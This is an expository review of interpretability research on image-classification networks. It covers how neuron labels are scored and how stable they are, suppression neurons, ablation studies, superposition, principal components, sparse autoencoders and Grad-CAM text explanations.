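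Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose correct description is known, such as those in the final layer. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best with 0.877 and cosine similarity came second with 0.867, while intersection over union reached 0.814 and recall 0.672. Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about cosine similarity because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

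Passing the two checks is a minimum requirement for a score, and a description can still do poorly on a score that passes them. For instance, LINE's average correlation of 0.047 on ordinary photographs means that its labels explain about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. A label that looks convincing next to a neuron's top images can therefore explain almost nothing about how the neuron responds to other images.

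### How labels change with the probing images

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat labelling as a sampling problem, in which a label's score on the probing images estimates its score over all images of that kind. If the images are a random sample and the list of candidate labels is finite, every estimate is probably within some margin r of the true score. The label with the highest estimate then has a true score at most 2r below that of the best label on the list.

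For accuracy, the margin is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of probing images, |C| is the number of candidate labels and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 images, Broden's 1,198 labels and a δ of 5%, r is 0.023, so the winner is at most 0.046 worse than the best label. With 100 images, it could be 0.46 worse.

The guarantee is less useful than it looks from these numbers, because accuracy failed both sanity checks. For intersection over union, n counts only the images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. With 600 such images per candidate, r rises to about 0.095, and the winner could score 0.19 lower than the best label. Network Dissection accepts labels with scores as low as 0.04, so a guarantee with a margin that large rules out very few labels.

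Yan and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness, but it only compares the chosen label with the other candidates. If every candidate describes the neuron badly, the guarantee still holds for the least bad one. The guarantee also applies only to images from the same source as the probing images.

To measure stability directly, they resampled the original probing images with replacement 100 times and relabelled each neuron every time. The table shows how often a neuron's most frequent label came up and how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

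| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

On a ResNet-50, about a third of CLIP-Dissect's runs gave a label other than the most frequent one, even though all the images came from the same collection. A different collection would probably change the labels more. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of the activations, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection was by far the less stable method on ConvNeXt-Base.

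Some label changes are harmless. As the number of probing images grew, CLIP-Dissect's label for one neuron changed from "merchandising" to "slogan" and then stayed at "signage". Another neuron's labels included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture", and the last would lead a user to quite different conclusions. Stable labels can also be inaccurate, since a method that labelled every neuron "thing" would be stable.

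Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels instead of one, large enough to cover 95 of the 100 runs. They give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the correct label, provided that this label is on the list and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin. Their proof assumes the 100 runs are independent, but the runs all reuse one collection of images, so an unrepresentative collection can make them all wrong together. The set is useful for showing that a label is uncertain, but the stated probability is less reliable.

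### Neurons that respond to an absence

All the descriptions so far name something whose presence activates the neuron. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons whose activation rises when a concept is absent. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from whatever detects that concept, and a source of positive activation that the concept can reduce.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3s − 2p), where s measures Irish setter features and p measures spaniel features. For a photograph of a setter with s = 1 and p = 0, the activation is 3. If spaniel features were also present, with p = 1, the activation would fall to 1. The neuron responds most strongly to setter features without spaniel features, which could help the network tell similar breeds apart.

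Most standard methods would find only the first half of this:

- A heatmap for "Irish setter" on a photograph of a setter can't mark spaniel features, because the photograph doesn't contain any.
- Top-activating images and ordinary feature visualization look for high activations, so they avoid the spaniel features.
- CLIP-Dissect and similar methods name what the top images have in common, which again is the setter.

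The compositional method of Mu and Andreas can produce a label such as "dog AND NOT spaniel", but the NOT means only that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with spaniels. The same label would fit both a neuron that doesn't respond to spaniels and one that spaniels suppress, because both may have an activation of zero after a ReLU.

Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression by pasting a 48 × 48 patch into a random corner of each of the 100 images that most activated a given neuron. They compared random patches with those that activate the neuron least and those that activate it most.

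| Average activation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Most activating patch | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, a random patch lowered the activation by about a tenth, while the least activating patch lowered it by 68% in one network and 83% in the other. The random patches control for the odd look of an image with a patch pasted in, so this is strong evidence of suppression. The evidence for the transformer is weaker, since a random patch produced 40% of the drop. Patches with the concepts that Mu and Andreas's formulas exclude lowered the activation no more than random patches did.

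Hesse and colleagues also looked at neurons that were important for particular ImageNet classes. One responded to features of border collies and was suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another large, furry dog. They repeatedly found this pattern for closely related classes, but they judged it by eye and don't say how common it is.

A network's use of absent features can also hide a bias. In a dataset of skin lesions, Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. A common remedy penalises the network during training if its heatmaps for benign images mark the patch. The researchers added a second penalty for treating the patch as evidence against "malignant". The table gives each network's accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

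| Training | No patches in the test images | Patches only on malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the patch as evidence for "benign" | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Both penalties | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With only the first penalty, the network recognised 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. With both penalties, it scored 0.81, the same as a network trained without patches. But its accuracy on the reversed images was 0.59, so some of the bias remained.

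The proposed remedies are small changes to existing methods. Feature visualization can minimise a neuron's activation, measured before the ReLU, instead of maximising it. A user can also apply a heatmap method to the "Irish setter" score on photographs of other breeds and look for negative values. Plain Grad-CAM's final ReLU would remove those values, so the user would need the version with reversed gradients.

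### Whether feature visualizations help people

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict how the neuron responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a neuron and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with top-activating photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% and 73%, respectively.

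The synthetic images contain information about the neuron, but the simpler method worked better. This test is also fairly easy because one photograph activates the neuron strongly and the other hardly at all, so someone who thinks of a "dog" neuron as an "animal" neuron will usually still pick the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a later crowdsourced test of this type close to AUC, a score that failed the check with added labels.

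*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim, made by supporters of feature visualization, that synthetic images isolate what causes a neuron's activation. Participants judged which of two grey squares, each covering part of a photograph, would change the neuron's activation more. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, 68% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with other kinds, including photographs. Reference images helped a little, but synthetic ones showed no clear advantage over the other kinds.

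Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated a more basic problem in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by building networks in which feature visualization produces arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the neurons respond to photographs. This is possible because the network can process synthetic images along a different path from photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process the two kinds of image quite differently, so the problem isn't limited to deliberate manipulation.

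### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

Tests of a neuron's description cannot establish that the neuron matters, because they compare its activations with images and do not measure the network's output. Ablation tests importance by changing the neuron. If researchers set one neuron to zero, keep everything else the same and see accuracy drop, that change must have caused the drop. A label records only that the neuron is active when a concept is present, and a gradient heatmap predicts the effect of a tiny change without testing it.

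Bau and colleagues used ablation to test the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they measured how accurately the network separated it from all the others, with guessing expected to score 50%. Using training images, they ranked the neurons by the effect of removing each one. They then removed groups of neurons and measured accuracy on new images.

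The four most important neurons for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 neurons, about 4% of the layer, nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and hardly affected anything else. Keeping only those 20 neurons preserved most of that ability. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

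Bau and colleagues chose these neurons by their effect before looking at their labels. The labels make sense for a ski resort, but it is easy to explain why four labels fit after seeing them. They offer two further pieces of evidence. Neurons that were important for many classes also tended to match their labels better. And when they altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network give a wrong class, the neurons that changed most were the ones ablation had identified as important. For example, when the network classified an altered photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom, the activations for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and those for beds, heads and sofas rose.

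A more direct test is to choose neurons by their labels, remove them, and measure the effect. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 neurons that best matched "tree" reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. This links the neurons' descriptions to their effects, though in a network that generates images instead of classifying them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other neurons must also contribute to it.

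### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether the neurons that are easiest to describe matter most. They measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μₘₐₓ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₋ₘₐₓ is its average activation over all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. The value is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

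Morcos and colleagues then removed the neurons one at a time and compared the damage with each neuron's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were no more important than others. They also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on individual neurons than those that had learned real patterns. They concluded that selective neurons may not be necessary for a network to perform well.

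Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one neuron barely changes the overall accuracy, and confirmed that removing selective neurons lowers it less. But they also measured the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered the overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, while the accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and for "bedroom" by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

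Removing another neuron, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. By this measure, more selective neurons were more important.

Looking for the worst-affected of 365 classes will always turn up some large accuracy losses, especially with only 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of neurons instead of single ones, and the largest losses were clearly smaller. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of neurons had almost no effect.

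In another test, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which class's accuracy would drop most when a neuron was removed, based on how well the neuron matched each labelled concept. They trained a simple model on three networks and tested it on two others, where it predicted the right class for 38.7% of the neurons. That is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, so a neuron's description does contain information about its effect, although most of the predictions were wrong.

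The two sets of results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues note. The losses per class are the relevant ones for explaining why a network called a photograph a bedroom. Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a neuron has a clear description. A neuron for wheels may be easy to describe but have low class selectivity, because cars, buses and bicycles all activate it. Morcos and colleagues note that they studied selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels.

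Ablation can't show whether networks need selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. Penalising it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

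In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos conclude that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. That conclusion goes further than the experiments, which show that a network can learn to work without selective neurons. An ordinarily trained network may still use the ones it has, as the bedroom example indicates. A later paper, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), reports that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data, so selective neurons may partly be left over from early training.

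### Redundancy and unnatural activations

A large drop after an ablation shows that the network relied on the neuron, but a small drop is inconclusive because a redundant neuron may make up for the loss. Leavitt and Morcos suggest this as one reason why earlier studies disagree. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who found, like Morcos and colleagues, that selective neurons seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. When Amjad and colleagues removed many neurons together, selectivity appeared beneficial.

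The other difficulty is that ablating a neuron puts the network in a state it wasn't trained for. The later layers learned to work with the neuron present, and real photographs may never produce activations in which it alone is inactive. Some of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from lost information about the image. Deleting patches from a photograph causes the same problem for tests of heatmaps.

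The choice of replacement value matters here too. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every image, and the later layers use it as a constant. Setting it to zero could ruin the output, but setting it to its average would change nothing. The average gives the better answer here because the neuron carries no information about what is in the picture.

Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero throughout. This may be because many neurons are inactive on most images. Zero is then a normal value for them, while a constant average would make a "bed" neuron weakly active even on images without a bed.

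## When a single neuron is the wrong part to explain

Describing or removing neurons one at a time makes most sense if a network stores each thing it has learned in its own neuron. The main objection to neuron-level analysis is that networks spread information over many neurons. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, and the network may recognise something that no single neuron detects.

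### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no feature that explains this. Explaining this neuron's activity as "the network saw a cat" could be wrong for any photograph with a car in it.

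A neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated images without being polysemantic. Neuron 361 in Achtibat and colleagues' VGG-16 responds to watermarks, whiskers and spiderwebs, but all of these contain thin white strokes, so one description covers them. People call a neuron polysemantic when they have looked for a common feature and not found one, but somebody may still find one later.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network representing more features than it has neurons. Here a feature is anything in an image that the network distinguishes. Each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons, and the directions overlap.

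Suppose a layer uses two neurons to represent three features. A cat activates only neuron 1, a car activates only neuron 2, and a flower activates both. A later layer can recover all three from the activations n₁ and n₂.

| Photograph | n₁ | n₂ | Cat: ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | Car: ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | Flower: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
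| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to cats and flowers, and neuron 2 responds to cars and flowers, so both are polysemantic. Neither responds only to flowers, yet the network can detect a flower when it appears alone. Ablation results are also confusing, because setting neuron 1 to zero stops the network from detecting cats and makes it classify flowers as cars.

Adding the third feature causes the errors in the last row. A cat and a car together produce the same activations as a flower, so the later layer gets all three answers wrong. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once. This is plausible for photographs, because any one photograph lacks most of the things a network can recognise.

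### Leavitt and Morcos's critique

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos make the broader objection that research on heatmaps and research on single neurons both treat intuitive pictures as evidence. A heatmap that highlights a cat's ears doesn't test any claim that could have turned out to be false, even though it feels like an explanation of how the network recognises cats. Researchers often assume, without checking, that their method reflects something real about the network and that the examples they show are typical.

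They name several habits that let such mistakes persist. Researchers rarely state a hypothesis precisely enough for an experiment to refute it, and they trust attractive pictures, don't verify their methods and measure too little. Many also skip controlled experiments with people, even when a method is meant to help people understand a network.

Leavitt and Morcos base their case against heatmaps largely on Adebayo and colleagues' randomization checks and on the studies in which heatmaps hardly helped people predict a network's output. They suggest that faulty heatmaps were convincing because gradient methods emphasise edges, which attract human attention, so the pictures look sensible whether or not they depend on the network. They also cite Sundararajan and colleagues, who showed that many methods can miss a feature that changed the prediction or mark one that had no effect, and Kindermans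 and colleagues, who found that many heatmaps change when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect the predictions.

For single neurons, they say that visualizations encourage three potentially misleading assumptions:

- The visualization is representative of the neuron's behaviour.
- The neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task or of the network's behaviour.
- The neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's behaviour.

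An example from Huszár shows how a neuron's optimal image can be unrepresentative of the images that activate it. Suppose a neuron responds to random noise, which looks like the static on an old television. The most probable image under this noise is an even grey square, because grey is the average value of every pixel. A method that searches for the neuron's optimal image may therefore produce a grey square, although the images that activate the neuron in practice are all static.

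Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed this "sentiment neuron", the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed, which is evidence against a neat division of labour among its neurons. Leavitt and Morcos mainly use research on class selectivity to show that a neuron's properties may not carry over to the network.

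They then show how to improve a weak hypothesis. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some doesn't show that the network uses them. A better version predicts that removing such neurons will lower accuracy.

In their strongest form, the single-neuron and combination explanations make competing predictions. If the network relies on single neurons, removing the neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective those neurons are. If it relies more on combinations of neurons, removing the activity along a "curve" direction that involves many neurons should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons does.

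The critique is a position paper without new experiments, and its argument against neurons depends heavily on disputed evidence about class selectivity. The large losses on particular classes that Zhou and colleagues found are close to the kind of evidence it requires, and they support analysing individual neurons. Its warning about pictures has held up better. Three years later, Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can be arbitrary.

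### Principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. For example, if two neurons only ever produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the first principal component is the diagonal. It accounts for all the variance, while each neuron accounts for half.

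By completeness, Dey and colleagues mean how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. They measured it in two ways, the first of which was the share of a layer's variance that the top components or neurons explain. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components to explain 80% of the variance, compared with 2,782 neurons. (Neurons in this layer have a single activation instead of a feature map.)

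Principal components were certain to explain at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because no other set of that many perpendicular directions can explain more. But the gap would be small if the neurons varied independently and by similar amounts. The large gap shows that the activations in this layer are strongly correlated, so someone who studies its neurons one at a time sees much of the same information repeatedly.

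The second measure was ablation. Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons cumulatively, starting with those of highest variance, and recorded ImageNet accuracy. In most layers, removing principal components did more damage. This is better evidence because it measures the effect on the network's output, and it resembles the test Leavitt and Morcos proposed. But each top component contains more variance than any neuron, so removing the same number of each isn't an equal intervention. Dey and colleagues also chose the directions by variance, not by what they detect, so the result doesn't show that the network stores, say, curves along a direction.

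To test interpretability, 22 participants compared two visualizations of the same neuron or principal component. One showed image patches ordered from lowest to highest value, and the other showed them shuffled. Participants had to pick the one with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was greatest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

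This test shows that people could see an order along the components, but not that they knew what a component represents. A series that gradually changes from dogs to cars would pass, although "dogs to cars" is no better a description than "cats and cars" is for the neuron. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) takes the opposite view and calls the lack of human interpretability a major limitation of principal components. It points out that the method chooses them to reconstruct the activations, without regard to meaning.

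*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, found another weakness of principal components. The group built artificial edge filters that differed in angle, stripe spacing, and whether they went from dark to light or light to dark. Principal components recovered the spacing and the light-dark order but missed the angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular directions, found all three. A layer also can't have more principal components than neurons, so in the example with cats, cars and flowers, two components would have to describe three features.

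Dey and colleagues made all their measured comparisons on AlexNet, a 2012 network, and they limit their advice to "networks like AlexNet". The advantage of combinations may not be unique to AlexNet, since *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that linear combinations of neurons captured coherent features better on average than single neurons did.

### Whether larger networks have clearer neurons

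If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, larger networks might need less of it and have neurons that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

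Zimmermann and colleagues used Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people choose which of two photographs activates a neuron more. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks. With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet didn't tend to have clearer neurons either.

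These scores depend on the task being easy. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with photographs that produced less extreme activations, starting with the 99th percentile. Performance fell sharply, and it was close to chance when participants had only synthetic reference images. Participants had learned to recognise what activates a neuron most, but this told them little about the rest of its behaviour.

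*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores aren't directly comparable between networks. The study repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the neuron. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, probably because the least activating images let them rule out an answer. ResNet-50 had beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80% in the original test, but the transformer does better when the scores are measured from these baselines.

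This casts doubt on small differences in the ranking, but it doesn't support the idea that larger networks have clearer neurons. The limited range of model sizes is a more serious problem. Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't test the largest vision model of the time because its developers hadn't released the weights. They also say they assume each feature corresponds to a single neuron. If a larger network represents clearer features as directions across several neurons, testing its neurons individually could miss the improvement.

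### How a sparse autoencoder replaces neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a new set of features from a layer's activations. Researchers train it after the original network, whose weights stay the same. Its input is the list of activations at one position of the image, which is one number per neuron in a convolutional layer or one patch token in a transformer.

The encoder turns this list, e, into a much longer list of feature activations, z, and the decoder uses z to rebuild the original:

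$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, b and b_enc are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which holds its direction: the amount it adds to each neuron when it is active. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

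The left-hand term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The right-hand term penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each input with few active features. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions from the earlier example: (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (1, 1) for flowers. It can rebuild the activations (1, 1) either from "flower" alone or from "cat" and "car" together. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for "flower" and 2λ for the pair, so "flower" has the lower training loss. That is the correct explanation when the photograph shows a flower, but not in the rare case where it shows a cat and a car.

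Unlike principal component analysis, the autoencoder can have more features than the layer has neurons. Researchers can describe its features with the same methods they use for neurons. But the autoencoder isn't trained to match human concepts, and Chiaburu and colleagues stress that a sparse, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that people can understand.

There is good evidence that learned features can be clearer than neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared the two in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 by testing whether 481 participants could recognise a common pattern in the top-activating images and find it in new ones. Participants did consistently better with learned features, especially in deeper layers. These features came from sparse autoencoders and related methods, such as non-negative matrix factorization.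 ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16, but only when the researchers compared learned features, which supports the suspicion that tests of neurons can hide differences between networks.

### What vision sparse autoencoders deliver

A September 2026 study by Chiaburu and colleagues is less encouraging. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens of three vision transformers (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP), using three image datasets. Every autoencoder had 12,288 features, compared with 384 numbers per token in DINOv2 and 768 in ViT and SigLIP.

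An automated score, adapted from research on language models, measured how well people could understand a feature. Software divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid and writes a caption for each square. A language model sees the captions and feature activations for five top-activating images and proposes a description of the feature. It then uses this description to predict the feature's activations in every square of ten other images, five top-activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

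| Autoencoder | Active features per patch | Variance reconstructed | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (ReLU and a penalty) | about 6,100 | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK (keeps only the largest activations) | about 2,400 | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (adds one feature at a time) | 100 | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

The ranges cover the nine combinations of transformer and dataset. All the autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, but the descriptions predicted those activations poorly. Even the best average, 0.43, corresponds to about 19% of the variation.

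The disappointing results may partly come from how Chiaburu and colleagues trained these autoencoders. The vanilla version uses about 6,100 active features to rebuild at most 768 numbers, so it does not break them down into a few parts. The TopK version also uses far more active features than numbers to rebuild. By contrast, Colin and colleagues allowed only 38 active features in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. The matching pursuit results are therefore the fairest test of the idea, and they are also the best on average, though still modest.

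A low score may reflect a poor caption, because a caption can leave out the detail that activates a feature. The score also uses a mixture of top-activating and random images, the kind of sample on which correlation failed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity check. Scoring separate squares should reduce this problem, since most images contain squares with low activations. Shuffling the captions lowered one autoencoder's score from 0.35 to about zero, so the score does depend on what the images show.

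Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against people in a small study, in which sixteen participants described two features and predicted their activations. Most recognised the features as "branches" and "water". The participants' scores for individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong.

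The most relevant result for choosing between features and neurons comes from a comparison on DINOv2 using photographs of birds. In the final layer, the vanilla autoencoder's features had an average description score of 0.349, compared with 0.276 for the transformer's own neurons. But the neurons had a higher monosemanticity score (0.060 compared with 0.050), which measures how closely the images that activate a feature or neuron resemble each other. Across the whole study, the two measures hardly correlated, so a claim that sparse autoencoders produce clearer features may depend on which measure a researcher reports.

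Learned features don't make capable networks easy to understand either. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw images that activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph. On a scale where guessing gives 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Among general-purpose models of similar size, it was about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and about 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. These differences could partly reflect how well an autoencoder suits each network. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, despite their having the lowest click score, which is the false sense of understanding that Leavitt and Morcos warned about.

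### The case for neurons

The strongest argument for treating neurons as the parts to explain is that a ReLU in a convolutional network acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends only on that neuron's own value. Its effect on a combination of neurons, such as the sum of two neurons (the diagonal direction), can't be predicted from the combined value alone. If the two neurons have the values 3 and −1, the ReLU replaces the −1 with zero, which raises their sum from 2 to 3. If both values are 1, the sum stays at 2.

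This favors features that line up with neurons. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concepts in AlexNet after rotating its activations, which suggests that its features line up with neurons to some extent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports that larger rotations caused larger losses, and that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in AlexNets trained on two other datasets.

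These findings are compatible with Dey and colleagues' results for the same design, because neurons can be much clearer than random directions and still less clear than well-chosen ones. The rotation experiment compares neurons only with random directions, not with directions chosen for a purpose, such as those from principal components or sparse autoencoders.

The ReLU argument is weaker for the patch tokens in Chiaburu and colleagues' study. Transformers add each layer's output to the tokens without then applying a nonlinearity to each number, so the individual numbers in a token have less of a special role. Zimmermann and colleagues took their transformer neurons from the feedforward layers, where a nonlinearity does act on each neuron.

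Studying neurons also requires no second model, such as an autoencoder. An autoencoder's features depend on its size, its sparsity and the details of its training, and Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found such features fragile or unstable. If an autoencoder reconstructs 89% of the variance, the missing 11% could also include something that mattered to a decision.

Some problems blamed on neurons may instead come from short descriptions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that neurons' effect on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs. A label based only on the images that activate a neuron most would then miss most of its effect, even if the neuron had one coherent function. Learned features have the same problem when researchers describe them from their top images.

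Researchers can ablate a neuron directly by changing one value that the network computes. To remove a learned feature, they have to subtract its direction, which usually changes many neurons at once and is a valid test only if the autoencoder found the right direction. But the information a network uses can be spread across many neurons, so ablating one may not be enough. Bau and colleagues had to remove 20 neurons to bring their scene classifier close to chance on "ski resort".

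## Explaining one decision through its neurons

To explain a single prediction in words, an investigator needs a list of the neurons that affected it and a description of each. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM, which provides a number for every neuron, with Network Dissection, which provides names.

### Text explanations from Grad-CAM weights

The Grad-CAM paper names the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the scene dataset Places365. For each photograph, it sorts these neurons by their Grad-CAM weight for the predicted class. The names of the top five serve as evidence for the class, and those of the bottom five as evidence against it.

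For a photograph of a bookstore, the top neurons included detectors of books and shelves, and the bottom ones included detectors of sky, road, water and cars. For a waterfall, the names included "water" and "stratified". The names can also help explain a mistake. The network labelled one photograph "rope bridge" although it contained no rope, and the important neurons detected water and bridges.

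In another case, the text left out the main evidence. The heatmap for "elevator door" highlighted the door, but the list of neurons included no door neuron. Selvaraju and colleagues named a neuron only if its intersection over union with a concept exceeded 0.05, and the door neurons scored below that. Printing "unnamed neuron" would at least have shown people who read only the text that something was missing.

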